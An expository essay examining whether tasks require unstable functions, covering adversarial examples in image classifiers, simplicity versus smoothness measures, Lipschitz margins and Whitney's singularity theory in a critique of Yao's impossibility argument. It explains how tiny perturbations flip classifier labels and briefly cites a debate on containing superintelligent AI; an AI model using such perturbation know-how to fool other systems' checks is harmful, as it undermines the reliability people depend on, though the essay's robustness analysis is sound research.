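# Do useful functions have to be complex and unstable? Simplicity, smoothness and the decision boundaries of learned models

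## The claim, and what it would mean for a task to require an unstable function

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "panda". In machine learning, an algorithm builds this function from labelled examples. The function is most often a neural network, a chain of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. These networks can be very accurate on new photographs and still make mistakes no person would. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with images that a network classified correctly. For every image they tried, they found a barely visible change that made the network give a wrong label. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

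Researchers still disagree about whether instability comes from the networks or from the tasks. Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, argues that because adversarial examples turn up everywhere, the functions that real-world tasks need are "not simple or smooth, but are themselves complex and catastrophe-ridden". A catastrophe here is a point where a tiny change in input produces a large change in behaviour. If so, a useful model would have to learn unstable boundaries between its labels, and no training method could remove them. The competing view is that natural tasks have smooth, low-complexity solutions that learned models can find.

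The sentence about tasks is the second step in a four-step proof. Yao first argues from singularity theory that almost every smooth function is full of catastrophes. The third step is that neural networks can approximate any continuous function, including the catastrophic ones, and Yao concludes that no system can be both useful and safe. The proof depends most on the claim about tasks, because only that claim connects what functions are typically like, or what networks can represent, to what a useful network must do.

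### The functions involved

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) uses the example of telling pandas from wombats. Suppose the pictures are in colour and measure 32 by 32 pixels, like those in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 images. Each picture is then a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides that space into regions.

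The target function assigns each input its correct label, according to the task's own standard. For pandas and wombats, the standard is what a person would answer. Petersen and Zech add a third value for inputs that show neither animal, such as pure noise. The target function also covers images that are not photographs. If faint speckle is added to a photograph of a panda, a person still sees a panda, so "panda" is still the correct label.

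The learned function is the assignment of labels to pictures that the trained network computes, usually in two stages. A score function turns the picture into a number that varies continuously with the pixels, and the classifier then labels the picture "panda" if the number is positive and "wombat" if it is negative. (With ten classes there are ten scores, and the classifier picks the class with the highest.) The decision boundary is the set of pictures at which the label changes, which in the two-class case are the pictures with a score of zero.

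Any classifier that uses both labels changes its answer abruptly at its boundary, however gently its score slopes there. Every useful classifier therefore has such a jump, so what matters is how many of the pictures people care about lie close to it. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) measures this for two-label problems with the boundary susceptibility probability, which is the chance that a randomly drawn input has, within a distance *r*, another input to which the classifier gives the opposite label. The paper compares a classifier's error rate under the worst changes of size up to *r* with the lowest error rate possible on unaltered inputs. It proves that the difference is at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and its boundary susceptibility probability, and at least half that sum.

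Learning theory defines the lowest possible error rate relative to a training distribution, a fixed but unknown source that produces some pictures and labels more often than others. It assumes that the training examples and new pictures both come from this source. The best possible classifier for that distribution, called the Bayes optimal classifier, gives each picture its more probable label. It can still be wrong. If a blurred shape is a panda six times in ten, the classifier answers "panda" and is wrong the other four times. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that a learning algorithm cannot compute this classifier directly because it has only a sample of the distribution.

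Perfect accuracy on the training distribution does not determine how a classifier treats speckled pandas, since the distribution may contain none. Petersen and Zech give a construction that shows this and works in two dimensions. Let every data point have the form (*a*, 0), with *a* between −1 and 1, and let the correct label be the sign of *a*, whatever the second coordinate is. The score *a* classifies all the data correctly. So does the score 0.01*a* + *b*, where *b* is the second coordinate, because *b* is zero throughout the data. At the point (0.5, 0), lowering *b* by 0.006 takes the second score from 0.005 to −0.001 and flips its label, although the correct label stays the same. Flipping the first classifier's label takes a change of 0.5, which also crosses the true boundary. Both classifiers are linear and classify all the data correctly, but a change about a hundred times smaller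 is enough to flip the second.

### Small changes and adversarial examples

Researchers most often measure a perturbation by the largest change it makes to any single number in the picture, called the ℓ∞ norm. Digital images usually store each number in 8 bits, which gives steps of 1/255. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that where the classes are well separated, a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that storage step. Yet they changed one network's label for a photograph with a perturbation of 0.007, about the size of one storage step on that network's number scale.

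They use arithmetic to explain how such small changes can have such a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* numbers, with weights of average size *m*. Shifting every number by ε in the harmful direction, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε × *m* × *n*. For the small panda pictures *n* is 3,072, so the combined effect is 3,072 times that of shifting one pixel value with an average-sized weight. Even a weighted sum, which is about as simple as a function gets, can therefore have adversarial examples.

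Petersen and Zech call an altered picture an adversarial example when it meets three conditions: it lies within a stated distance of the original, the target function gives both pictures the same label, and the learned function is right about the original but wrong about the altered version. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) drops the second condition for convenience. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) builds its definition around that condition, because a perturbation that changes the true label produces an ordinary error if the model misses the change. The choice makes little difference for images that still look the same to a person and that the model originally got right, but it matters a great deal for the question of what tasks require. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal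 and colleagues, 2025) points out that the target function has no adversarial examples when the condition is kept. Finding one therefore shows that the learned function differs from the target.

The same researchers warn against trusting the pixel measure at large sizes. They altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a maximum pixel change of 240/255. Noise, motion blur and a shift in saturation left it recognisable as a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else. A classifier that gave the same answer under every change of that size would get the last picture wrong. "Unstable" therefore has a definite meaning only for a specified size of perturbation. The same is true of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model labels correctly under every perturbation up to that size.

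### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The "universal approximators" in Yao's title are families of functions that can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. The universal approximation theorem shows that neural networks are one such family. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance, some network with a single layer of units between input and output stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region, provided the nonlinear step in its units is not a polynomial. So if some continuous score separates pandas from wombats, some network comes close to that score.

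This leaves open how many units the network needs and whether training will find it. Goodfellow and colleagues made the second point in 2014. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) strengthened it by proving that for some standard training objectives, a near-optimal network exists but no algorithm, even a randomized one, computes it with probability better than one half.

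The theorem also describes a family of networks, not any single trained network. The family can approximate every continuous function, whether flat or wildly varying. Polynomials are universal approximators too, as Petersen and Zech show, but that doesn't make a parabola unstable. Yao is right that networks *can* represent functions full of sudden changes. Whether a useful network *must* do so depends on whether its task requires such a function, and "requires" can mean several things.

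### Four meanings of "requires"

1. Abrupt labels. The correct labels themselves change under tiny changes of input.
2. No stable solution. Every function accurate enough to be useful is unstable.
3. No affordable stable solution. Every accurate function that is small enough to use, or that anyone could learn from a feasible amount of data and computing, is unstable.
4. Training misses the stable solution. Accurate and stable functions are within reach, but present methods return unstable ones.

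In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues made a similar list of possible reasons why all known classification algorithms were vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm. The list here combines the second and third reasons into one case, where a stable solution exists but takes too many resources to find. It also adds abrupt labels, which their list omits, because Yao's wording makes this necessary.

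If the correct label for panda images changed abruptly, an invisible change to the pixels could turn a picture of a panda into a picture of a wombat. When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples, they assumed that changes too small to see do not normally alter what an image shows, even though such changes altered the network's labels. Other tasks may differ, since changing one digit in a sum changes the correct answer.

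The claim that a task has no stable solution is at least as strong as the claim that its correct labels change abruptly, because the target function is itself an accurate function. If the correct labels hold steady around nearly all inputs, then the target function is both accurate and stable, so a stable solution exists. Bubeck and colleagues argue in a similar way when they cite human vision, which seems to combine low error with robustness, as evidence against the view that no robust classifier exists. The claim is also a matter of degree. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) calls the question in its title ill-posed, because every classification problem has some limit on robustness that no classifier can exceed, but that limit depends on the data, the strength of the adversary and how perturbations are measured.

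Zhang and colleagues calculate how such a limit scales in the worst case for a learner who knows the distribution completely. Suppose the probability that a picture shows a panda changes at a bounded rate as the pixels change, and the share of inputs for which this probability is within *t* of one half is at most proportional to the square root of *t*. If an adversary can change each input by at most *r*, the unavoidable extra error grows as *r* to the power 3/4, so dividing *r* by sixteen divides the extra error by about eight. Some extra error remains for every *r* above zero, but it shrinks to zero as *r* does, which is a much weaker result than instability at almost every input.

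The claim can also mean that a stable solution exists but requires too much data, computation or network size. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that still work on new data, and stresses how much the amount of training data matters. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which the obstacle is computation. A simple linear rule solves it, and a modest number of examples contains enough information to identify a robust rule, but finding that rule is intractable for any algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data, a class that includes the standard methods for training networks. Bastounis and colleagues say their main theorem shows that training fails to find stable networks that exist, but their proof is closer to a result about size. They construct tasks on which, given enough data points,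 every network of a fixed size misclassifies some of those points after an arbitrarily small change to at most two input coordinates. A network whose dimensions depend on the data correctly classifies all the points and their surroundings. These are existence proofs on purpose-built problems. They establish that a stable solution can be hard to obtain for some tasks, but leave open whether recognising pandas is one of them.

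A task does not require an unstable function if a stable solution exists and training merely misses it. In the two-dimensional example, a learner that returned 0.01*a* + *b* would produce an unstable function every time, even though the stable score *a* was available. If all current methods shared this failure, that would be good evidence about the methods and a serious practical problem for anyone who relies on them, but it could not support a theorem that no useful system can be safe.

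Yao's paper uses more than one of these meanings. Its abstract calls real-world tasks "themselves catastrophic", which is the claim that the labels are abrupt. A later argument, that a network needs more complexity to be useful than it can have and remain safe, amounts to saying that no stable solution exists. The conclusion attributes the problem to "the very act of learning from finite data", which is a claim about whether learners have the resources to find a stable solution. Each claim would need its own evidence. Trained networks have adversarial examples, but that is consistent with all four meanings and so cannot decide among them. Measurements of how far apart pandas and wombats lie in a dataset bear on whether a stable solution exists, and counts of examples, parameters and computing time bear on whether a learner has enough resources to find one. If a new training method produced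 a stable and accurate classifier from the same data and at the same size, that would show that the old methods were at fault.

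## Simplicity and smoothness are different properties

Yao describes the functions that real tasks need as "not simple or smooth", as if they were one property. A function is simple if a short set of instructions produces it. It is smooth if small changes to its input make only small changes to its output. Some functions have only one of these properties, so a task that follows short rules may still not be smooth.

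Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on what "simple" means and lists several definitions from recent research, including a decision boundary with few straight pieces, a low frequency, a small number of parameters needed to learn the function, and a short program. Low frequency is a kind of smoothness, so a paper that reports a "simplicity bias" in neural networks may be describing a preference for smooth functions. The reader has to check which measure the researchers used.

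### Measuring simplicity

The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed programming language. (The choice of language matters somewhat.)

A function that reads 11 bits and returns 0 or 1 has 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible inputs, so a string of 2,048 bits, listing the output for each input in order, specifies it completely. No such function needs a program much longer than this string, because the program can contain the string. Some functions have far shorter programs. Parity, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 otherwise, takes one line of code that adds up the bits and returns the remainder after dividing by two, and the same line works for a million bits.

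Most functions have no program much shorter than the full list of their answers. For 2,048 yes-or-no answers, there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible lists but fewer than 2²⁰³⁸ programs shorter than 2,038 bits, so fewer than one function in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of counting to explain why almost any function picked at random is complex. A random labelling, where a coin toss decides every answer, is therefore almost always complex.

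No algorithm can compute description length in general, so experiments rely on stand-ins. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, compress the string of answers with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which reads along the string and adds a word to its dictionary whenever the current stretch has not occurred before. Their measure is

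K_LZ = log₂(N) × (W₁ + W₂) / 2

where N is the length of the string, and W₁ and W₂ are the numbers of dictionary words when the algorithm reads it forwards and backwards. A string of all zeros or all ones scores just log₂(N). For parity on 11 bits, the string begins 0110 1001 1001 0110, and each time it doubles in length the new half consists of two blocks that have already occurred. That limits the dictionary to 22 words, so parity scores at most 11 × 22 = 242. A typical coin-toss string of the same length scores around 2,000 or more.

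The score depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the function. If the inputs are shuffled, parity's outputs look random too. Valle Pérez and colleagues list the inputs in numerical order and argue that such a simple ordering has a negligible effect. They also mention a problem that reordering can't fix. A short program can print the digits of pi, but Lempel-Ziv compression finds no repetition in them, so they get a high complexity score. A low score is therefore good evidence that a function is simple, but a high score is weaker evidence that it is complex.

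*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives a more direct theoretical link between description length and networks. For the class of networks it studies, the smallest weights that can produce a string grow in proportion to K / log₂(K), where K is the string's description length and the weights are measured by summing a fixed power of their sizes.

### Measuring smoothness

The smallest possible change to the input of a function of bits is to flip one bit. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, defines the sensitivity of a function at an input as the number of single flips that change the answer. The average sensitivity is its mean over all inputs. Every flip changes parity, so parity on 11 bits has sensitivity 11 at every input. Its average sensitivity is also 11, which is the highest possible, as *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) points out.

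The majority function, by comparison, checks whether there are more ones than zeros. Flipping a given bit changes the outcome only if the other ten split five to five. This happens for 252 of their 1,024 arrangements, a share of 0.246, so adding up over 11 bits gives an average sensitivity of about 2.7. In a random labelling, a flip changes the answer half the time, for an average near 5.5. Parity is therefore about twice as sensitive as a function with no pattern, even though a one-line program can compute it.

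Average sensitivity doesn't show how sensitivity is distributed across inputs. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) notes that majority responds to single flips only when ones and zeros nearly balance. On 11 bits, 924 of the 2,048 inputs contain five or six ones. Six different flips change the answer at each of these inputs, and no flip changes it at the other 1,124. With 101 bits, the average sensitivity rises to about 8, but the share of inputs where at least one flip changes the answer falls from 45% to 16%. Valle Pérez and colleagues use this share as another measure, the critical sample ratio. Zhang and colleagues use its counterpart for classifiers, the boundary susceptibility probability.

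For numerical inputs the standard measure is the Lipschitz constant. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, define it as the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(z)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − z‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and z. The double bars stand for distance. For a function of one variable, L is the steepest slope on its graph, and a jump makes it infinite. The wave sin(100x) has a Lipschitz constant of 100, though its formula is very short.

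Frequency gives a different view of the same wave. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) break a function into sine waves and take the average frequency, weighted by strength:

C = Σ (k × aₖ) / Σ aₖ

where aₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function made of a wave of frequency 1 with strength 0.9 and a wave of frequency 10 with strength 0.1 scores 1.9.

Functions of bits also have frequencies, with parities in place of sine waves. O'Donnell shows that every such function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets of the bits. The average sensitivity is the sum of the squared weights, each multiplied by the size of its subset. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, majority on three bits is ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃. Each squared weight is ¼, so the average sensitivity is ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5. Parity on all 11 bits is a single parity term with the highest possible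 frequency.

Trained networks have too many input dimensions for a full Fourier analysis to be convenient. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, therefore pick two training examples, move in small steps along the straight line between them, and add up every rise and fall in the network's output:

TV = average of |f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

Here x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the points along one line, and the average is over many pairs of examples. This quantity is called the total variation. An output that rises from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1, whether it rises steadily or in a single step, and one that goes from 0 to 1 and back five times has 10. The total variation therefore measures how often the output swings but not how steeply.

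Smoothness also depends on the scale of the output. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) argue that measures based on output changes cannot reliably distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. Multiplying a score by ten also multiplies its total variation and Lipschitz constant by ten, but its average frequency stays the same because the factor cancels.

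### Four functions that separate the two properties

| Function | Description | Response to small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: is the reading above 20? | Simple: one comparison | Smooth: the score "reading minus 20" has slope 1, and the label changes at one point |
| Parity on 11 bits | Simple: one line | Not smooth: all 11 flips change the answer |
| Slow curve through fifty random heights | Not simple: about 500 bits | Smooth: slope never above 0.016 |
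| Random labelling of all 11-bit inputs | Not simple: about 2,048 bits | Not smooth: about half of all flips change the answer |

The curve joins fifty random heights between 0 and 1, each recorded to ten binary digits and placed 100 units apart, with half a cosine wave between neighbours. Its slope can't exceed π/200, or about 0.016. But no short program is likely to generate the heights, so describing the curve takes around 500 bits for them. Placing the heights 1,000 units apart would make the curve ten times flatter and leave the description almost unchanged. A smooth function can hold any amount of arbitrary information if it has a wide enough range of inputs. Naming thousands of animal species from photographs might be a task of this kind, because it requires learning many facts but the right answer stays the same when a photograph changes slightly.

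Outside deliberately built examples, simplicity and smoothness often go together. Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that frequency and Lempel-Ziv compressibility correlate closely across networks with random weights, and Paren expects the various definitions of "simple" to agree for most functions met in practice. Valle Pérez and colleagues also saw correlations, but found that the measures differ in which regularities they pick up. These findings concern the functions that networks compute. The functions that tasks require need not show the same correlation, and parity, an ordinary task in computing, is a counterexample.

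### The score and the boundary

A classifier's label jumps at the boundary, so only its score can have a finite Lipschitz constant. That constant alone doesn't measure how easy the classifier is to fool. Multiplying a score by 1,000 multiplies its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but a score of zero is still zero, so the boundary and every adversarial example stay where they were. Béthune and colleagues likewise note that dividing any ordinary network's scores by their Lipschitz constant gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that is exactly as accurate and as easy to fool as before.

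An input's label is better protected when the size of its score is larger relative to the Lipschitz constant L. With two classes, the label can change only if the score goes from f(x) to zero. The score changes by at most L per unit of distance, so no change to the input smaller than |f(x)|/L can flip the label. With more classes, the margin M is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up, and *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves that the label is safe up to a distance of M / (√2 × L). The √2 accounts for the top score falling while the runner-up rises.

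Suppose one network has a margin of 2 and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its label is guaranteed not to change within a distance of 1.41 from the input. Another has a margin of 2,000 but a Lipschitz constant of 10,000, so its guarantee extends only to 0.14. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of work on such networks, warns that a large margin means nothing for robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known and small. It adds that a network with a constant of 1, trained without regard to margins, yields guarantees that are correct but close to zero.

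Petersen and Zech's two linear scores, *a* and 0.01*a* + *b*, are almost equally smooth, with Lipschitz constants of 1 and 1.00005. The hundredfold difference in their robustness comes entirely from their margins.

The guarantee is a minimum, and the true distance to the boundary may be larger. It is usually useless for ordinary networks because computing L exactly is NP-hard, which means no efficient method is known. An easier alternative is to bound L by multiplying the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, even if the network as a whole never stretches any distance by nearly that much.

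A classifier with a complicated boundary can still have a smooth score. Béthune and colleagues prove that for any two-class classifier whose classes are closed sets (sets that include their own edges), some score with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gives exactly the same labels. One such score is the signed distance, which is the distance from an input to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input by some amount can't change its distance to the boundary by more than that amount, however convoluted the boundary is. The researchers trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to fit this score for a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal outline.

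They also trained one on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 categories, after replacing the labels with random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels. Writing down random labels for the 50,000 training photographs takes about 332,000 bits, so the labelling was far from simple. A smooth score can fit random labels on photographs because the photographs are far enough apart for the score to rise and fall between them. The random labelling in the table covers every 11-bit string, and each string has 11 immediate neighbours, so the score has no such room.

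When the score is the signed distance, its steepness is always 1, and only each input's distance from the boundary varies. Yao's claim about tasks holds only if that distance is tiny for real inputs, as it is for every input of parity. But even a very convoluted boundary can lie entirely in regions of pixel space far from any photograph.

### Smoothness depends on the encoding and the distance

Whether two inputs are close depends on how we encode them and how we measure the distance between them. Teney and colleagues (2025) give the day of the week as an example of an input where a small change can alter the answer abruptly, and contrast it with images, where similar inputs mostly have similar labels. Suppose a shop closes on Wednesdays and Sundays. If the days are numbered from 1 for Monday to 7 for Sunday, the answer to "is it open?" changes three times along the number line, and no single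 cut-off separates open days from closed ones. If the same hours are instead encoded with seven on-off indicators, one for each day, any two days are equally far apart, and a plain weighted sum, with +1 for open days and −1 for closed ones, gets every answer right.

Parity itself becomes smooth in the right encoding. If we replace each of the 11 bits with the parity of all the bits up to and including it, we lose no information, because comparing neighbouring bits recovers the original string. The parity of the original string is now the last bit of the new one, so the average sensitivity drops from 11 to 1. The description length hardly changes, because the re-encoding is a short program. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove a related result for models that write out intermediate steps. If a model produces these running parities one at a time,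 the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the input is.

The choice of distance matters just as much. Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum takes 3,072 pixel values and gives each a weight of size *m*. Its Lipschitz constant is 3,072*m* when distance means the largest change to any single pixel value, but only √3,072 × *m*, or about 55*m*, when distance is Euclidean. If every pixel value changes by the same amount, a guarantee against Euclidean changes of size *r* therefore covers only amounts up to about *r*/55.

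Neither distance measures differences in meaning very well. Shifting a picture of fine black and white stripes sideways by one stripe flips every pixel. The Euclidean distance between the two pictures is about 55, the largest possible for their size, but both show stripes. Changing only four pixels, a distance of about 3.5, may be enough to close the gap in a handwritten C and turn it into an O.

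Chang and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, and measured separately how strongly its scores responded to broad shapes and to fine detail in the images. When they replaced the sharp-cornered units in one version of the model with progressively smoother ones, the response to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.33, while the response to broad shapes barely changed, from 3.28 to 3.22. Total variation, adjusted for the distance between images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32.

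## Singularities, kinks and the claim that catastrophes are everywhere

Part of Yao's argument, which does not depend on the task, is that almost all smooth functions and almost all large networks are unstable at nearly every input. If so, it would hardly matter whether the target function for pandas is simple or smooth, because any network large enough to learn it would be unstable anyway. Yao posted the paper in July 2025, and nobody appears to have published a reply. Several of the proofs are only sketches, but the paper gives enough formulas and worked examples to check them.

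### What counts as a catastrophe

Yao calls the unstable points "(ε, δ)-catastrophic" without defining the term. In the proof sketches, δ is the radius of a ball around the input, which suggests a definition modelled on continuity. A function would be (ε, δ)-catastrophic at an input if some change of size δ or less moves the output by more than ε, and (ε, δ)-safe there otherwise.

An input that is safe against changes up to 0.01 is also safe against changes up to 0.001, so the share of safe inputs never falls as δ shrinks. If the function is continuous on a closed and bounded region, then for any ε above zero, some δ above zero makes every input safe. Mathematicians call this uniform continuity. If the function has a Lipschitz constant L, then δ = ε/L is small enough.

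Labels are different because they jump at the decision boundary, so an arbitrarily small change to an input on the boundary can change its label. But if the boundary has zero volume, the share of inputs within a distance δ of it shrinks to zero as δ does.

### What Whitney's theorem establishes

Yao's Theorem 3.1 rests on Hassler Whitney's 1955 work on smooth maps from one plane to another. A cloth pressed flat on a table illustrates such a map, since each point of the cloth lands on a point of the table. A singularity is a point where the derivative of the map loses rank. For maps between planes, this means that moving the input in some direction leaves the output unchanged to first order. On the cloth, these points lie along the creases.

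Ruas (2022), in *Old and new results on density of stable mappings*, reviews what Whitney proved. Only two kinds of singular point survive every small change to the map, and with suitable coordinates each has a standard form:

fold: (x, y) → (x², y)

cusp: (x, y) → (xy − x³, y)

The fold map is singular along the line x = 0. The cusp map is singular along the parabola y = 3x². Every point on that parabola is a fold except the origin, which is the cusp. In general, folds lie along curves and cusps are isolated points on them. A curve has no area, so an input picked at random has probability zero of being singular.

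Cusps are also few enough to count. For a typical map given by two polynomials of degrees d₁ and d₂ in complex coordinates, Ruas gives the number of cusps as d₁² + d₂² + 3d₁d₂ − 6d₁ − 6d₂ + 7. If both polynomials have degree ten, the map has 387 cusps over its whole domain. *Whitney fold&cusp for algebraic surfaces, and singularities of discriminants* (Esterov, Vladimirov and Yuran, 2026) derives similar counts for projections of surfaces onto a plane.

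Yao probably reached a different conclusion because of the word "dense". Whitney proved that the maps with only folds and cusps are dense among all smooth maps, which means that every smooth map has one of them arbitrarily close to it. Yao takes the theorem to mean that almost every function is "dense with singularities", so that singular points lie arbitrarily close to every input. That is a claim about points within one map, and Whitney's theorem implies the opposite, because the singular points of a typical map lie only on thin curves. The survey *Around the topological classification problem of polynomial maps* (2025) calls maps with only folds and cusps "excellent", which is Whitney's own word, and restates the result that a generic smooth map between surfaces is excellent.

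Classifiers have far more than two inputs, and singularities are harder to classify in higher dimensions. Whitney hoped that stable maps would be dense for any number of inputs and outputs. As Ruas recounts, René Thom found a counterexample in 1959 with nine inputs and nine outputs, and John Mather later worked out exactly which dimensions make stable maps dense. Singular points are still sparse. Thom's transversality theorem implies that a typical map with n inputs and p outputs, where n is at least p, is singular on a set of dimension p − 1. For a classifier that turns 3,072 pixel values into ten scores, this set has nine dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional input space.

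With a single score, the set has dimension zero. Marston Morse had already shown that a typical smooth function with one output has only isolated critical points, where its slope is zero in every direction, like the peaks, pits and passes of a landscape. A function is a Morse function if the matrix of its second derivatives is invertible at each of these points. For example, x² meets this condition at zero, but x³ does not.

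Kuehn and Kuntz (2024), in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, prove a version of this for neural networks. They study networks with one output and smooth, strictly monotonic activation functions. If the layers never get wider from input to output, the score has no critical points for almost all weights. If the layers widen beyond the number of inputs and then narrow again, critical points can occur, but the network is a Morse function for all weights outside a set of measure zero, so those points are isolated. Only networks with a bottleneck, a narrow layer between wider ones, may fail to be Morse functions for a larger set of weights.

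The same paper supports one of Yao's claims, that a universal approximator must be able to produce singularities. Kuehn and Kuntz show that a network without critical points can't approximate the squared distance from a given point. If the region of inputs contains a ball of radius r around that point, the network is off by at least r²/2 somewhere. But the singularity it lacks is the bottom of a bowl, where nothing unstable happens and the output is least sensitive to the input. At the lowest point of x², moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by 0.0001. The same move starting from x = 1, where the function has no singularity, changes the output by 0.0201, about 200 times as much.

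### How a smooth function can produce a jump

Catastrophe theory, which Thom developed from this mathematics, does deal with sudden jumps. They occur when the output is not the value of a smooth function but the place where that function is lowest. Consider

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − bx

where b is a number that someone can adjust. When b is zero, V has two equally deep pits, at x = −1 and x = 1. At b = −0.01 the left pit is slightly deeper, and at b = 0.01 the right one is. So if the output is the position of the lowest point, it jumps from about −1 to about 1 as b passes zero, although V itself changes by no more than 0.02 anywhere between the pits. A ball that stays in its pit for as long as the pit exists jumps later. If it starts on the left and b rises, the pit disappears when b reaches about 0.385, and the ball goes from −0.58 to 1.15.

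Adding a second adjustable number, a, connects this to Whitney's cusp. If the middle term becomes −ax²/2, the flat points of V are where b = x³ − ax. The map from (x, a) to (b, a) is then the cusp map with one sign reversed, and it is smooth. The jumps appear in the reverse direction, from the settings a and b to the position x, because some settings have three possible positions.

A classifier resembles the lowest-point rule because it returns the class with the highest score. Where two scores tie for highest, a tiny change in either can switch the label. These ties make up the decision boundary, so applying catastrophe theory reveals no further jumps.

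A real catastrophe doesn't make most inputs unsafe either. The lowest point of V jumps only where b is zero and a is positive. If a and b both range from −1 to 1, only about 0.5% of the settings lie within 0.01 of a jump.

### Typical functions and trained networks

Yao argues that because large networks can approximate any smooth function, a property that almost all smooth functions have must also hold for almost all large networks. This doesn't follow. Fractions can approximate every real number, and almost all real numbers are irrational, but no fraction is irrational. Yao also says that the catastrophic functions have "measure 1", which is a statement about probability, whereas Whitney's theorem is about which maps are close to each other. The space of all smooth functions has no standard probability measure, and Yao doesn't construct one.

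Even a correct theorem about randomly chosen networks would not settle how trained ones behave, because training picks out functions that fit particular data, and those may be very unusual. Almost every function of 11 bits is complex, but programmers constantly use parity, which is simple. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a similar objection to an argument about computability. The argument is that a sufficiently powerful AI could run any program, nobody can predict in general what an arbitrary program will do, and so nobody could contain the AI. The response objects that "the problems we face and are interested in are not arbitrary". A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, and we don't usually conclude from that that people are unpredictable in principle.

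Random networks have adversarial examples because they are almost linear around an input, not because of singularities such as folds or cusps. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proves that, in networks of fixed depth with random weights, a small step along the slope of the score flips the score's sign with high probability. Relative to the length of the input, the step needs to be no longer than a constant divided by the square root of the number of input coordinates. The proof works because the slope hardly changes over a fairly large ball around the input, so the network behaves almost like a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues described the same mechanism.

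When Bartlett and colleagues let the number of layers in a random network grow as a power of the number of inputs, the network computed a function so close to constant that it had no adversarial examples. This is the opposite of the effect Yao predicts for depth, since Theorem 3.1 would make almost all sufficiently complex networks catastrophic.

### Kinks and linear regions

Most of Yao's numbers are for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, called linear regions, that meet at kinks, where the slope changes but the output doesn't jump. Yao treats the kinks as "the loci of catastrophes".

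The absolute value of x is the simplest example. It is the sum of two ReLUs, one applied to x and one to −x. Its slope switches from −1 to 1 at zero, but moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01, even at zero. The Lipschitz constant is 1, so δ = ε works at every point. If a classifier uses |x| + 1 as its score, the score has a kink at zero but the label never changes.

Counting kinks doesn't measure steepness either. If we approximate x² between −1 and 1 with 1,000 straight pieces of equal width, we get 999 kinks, but the slope changes by only 0.004 at each and never exceeds 2. With more pieces, the slope changes even less at each kink. A function that stays at 0, climbs to 1 between x = 0 and x = 0.000001, and then stays at 1 has only two kinks but reaches a slope of a million. Bartlett and colleagues prove something similar for random networks. The slope can change abruptly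 at kinks, but their upper limit on how much it changes over a very short step falls as the layers get wider.

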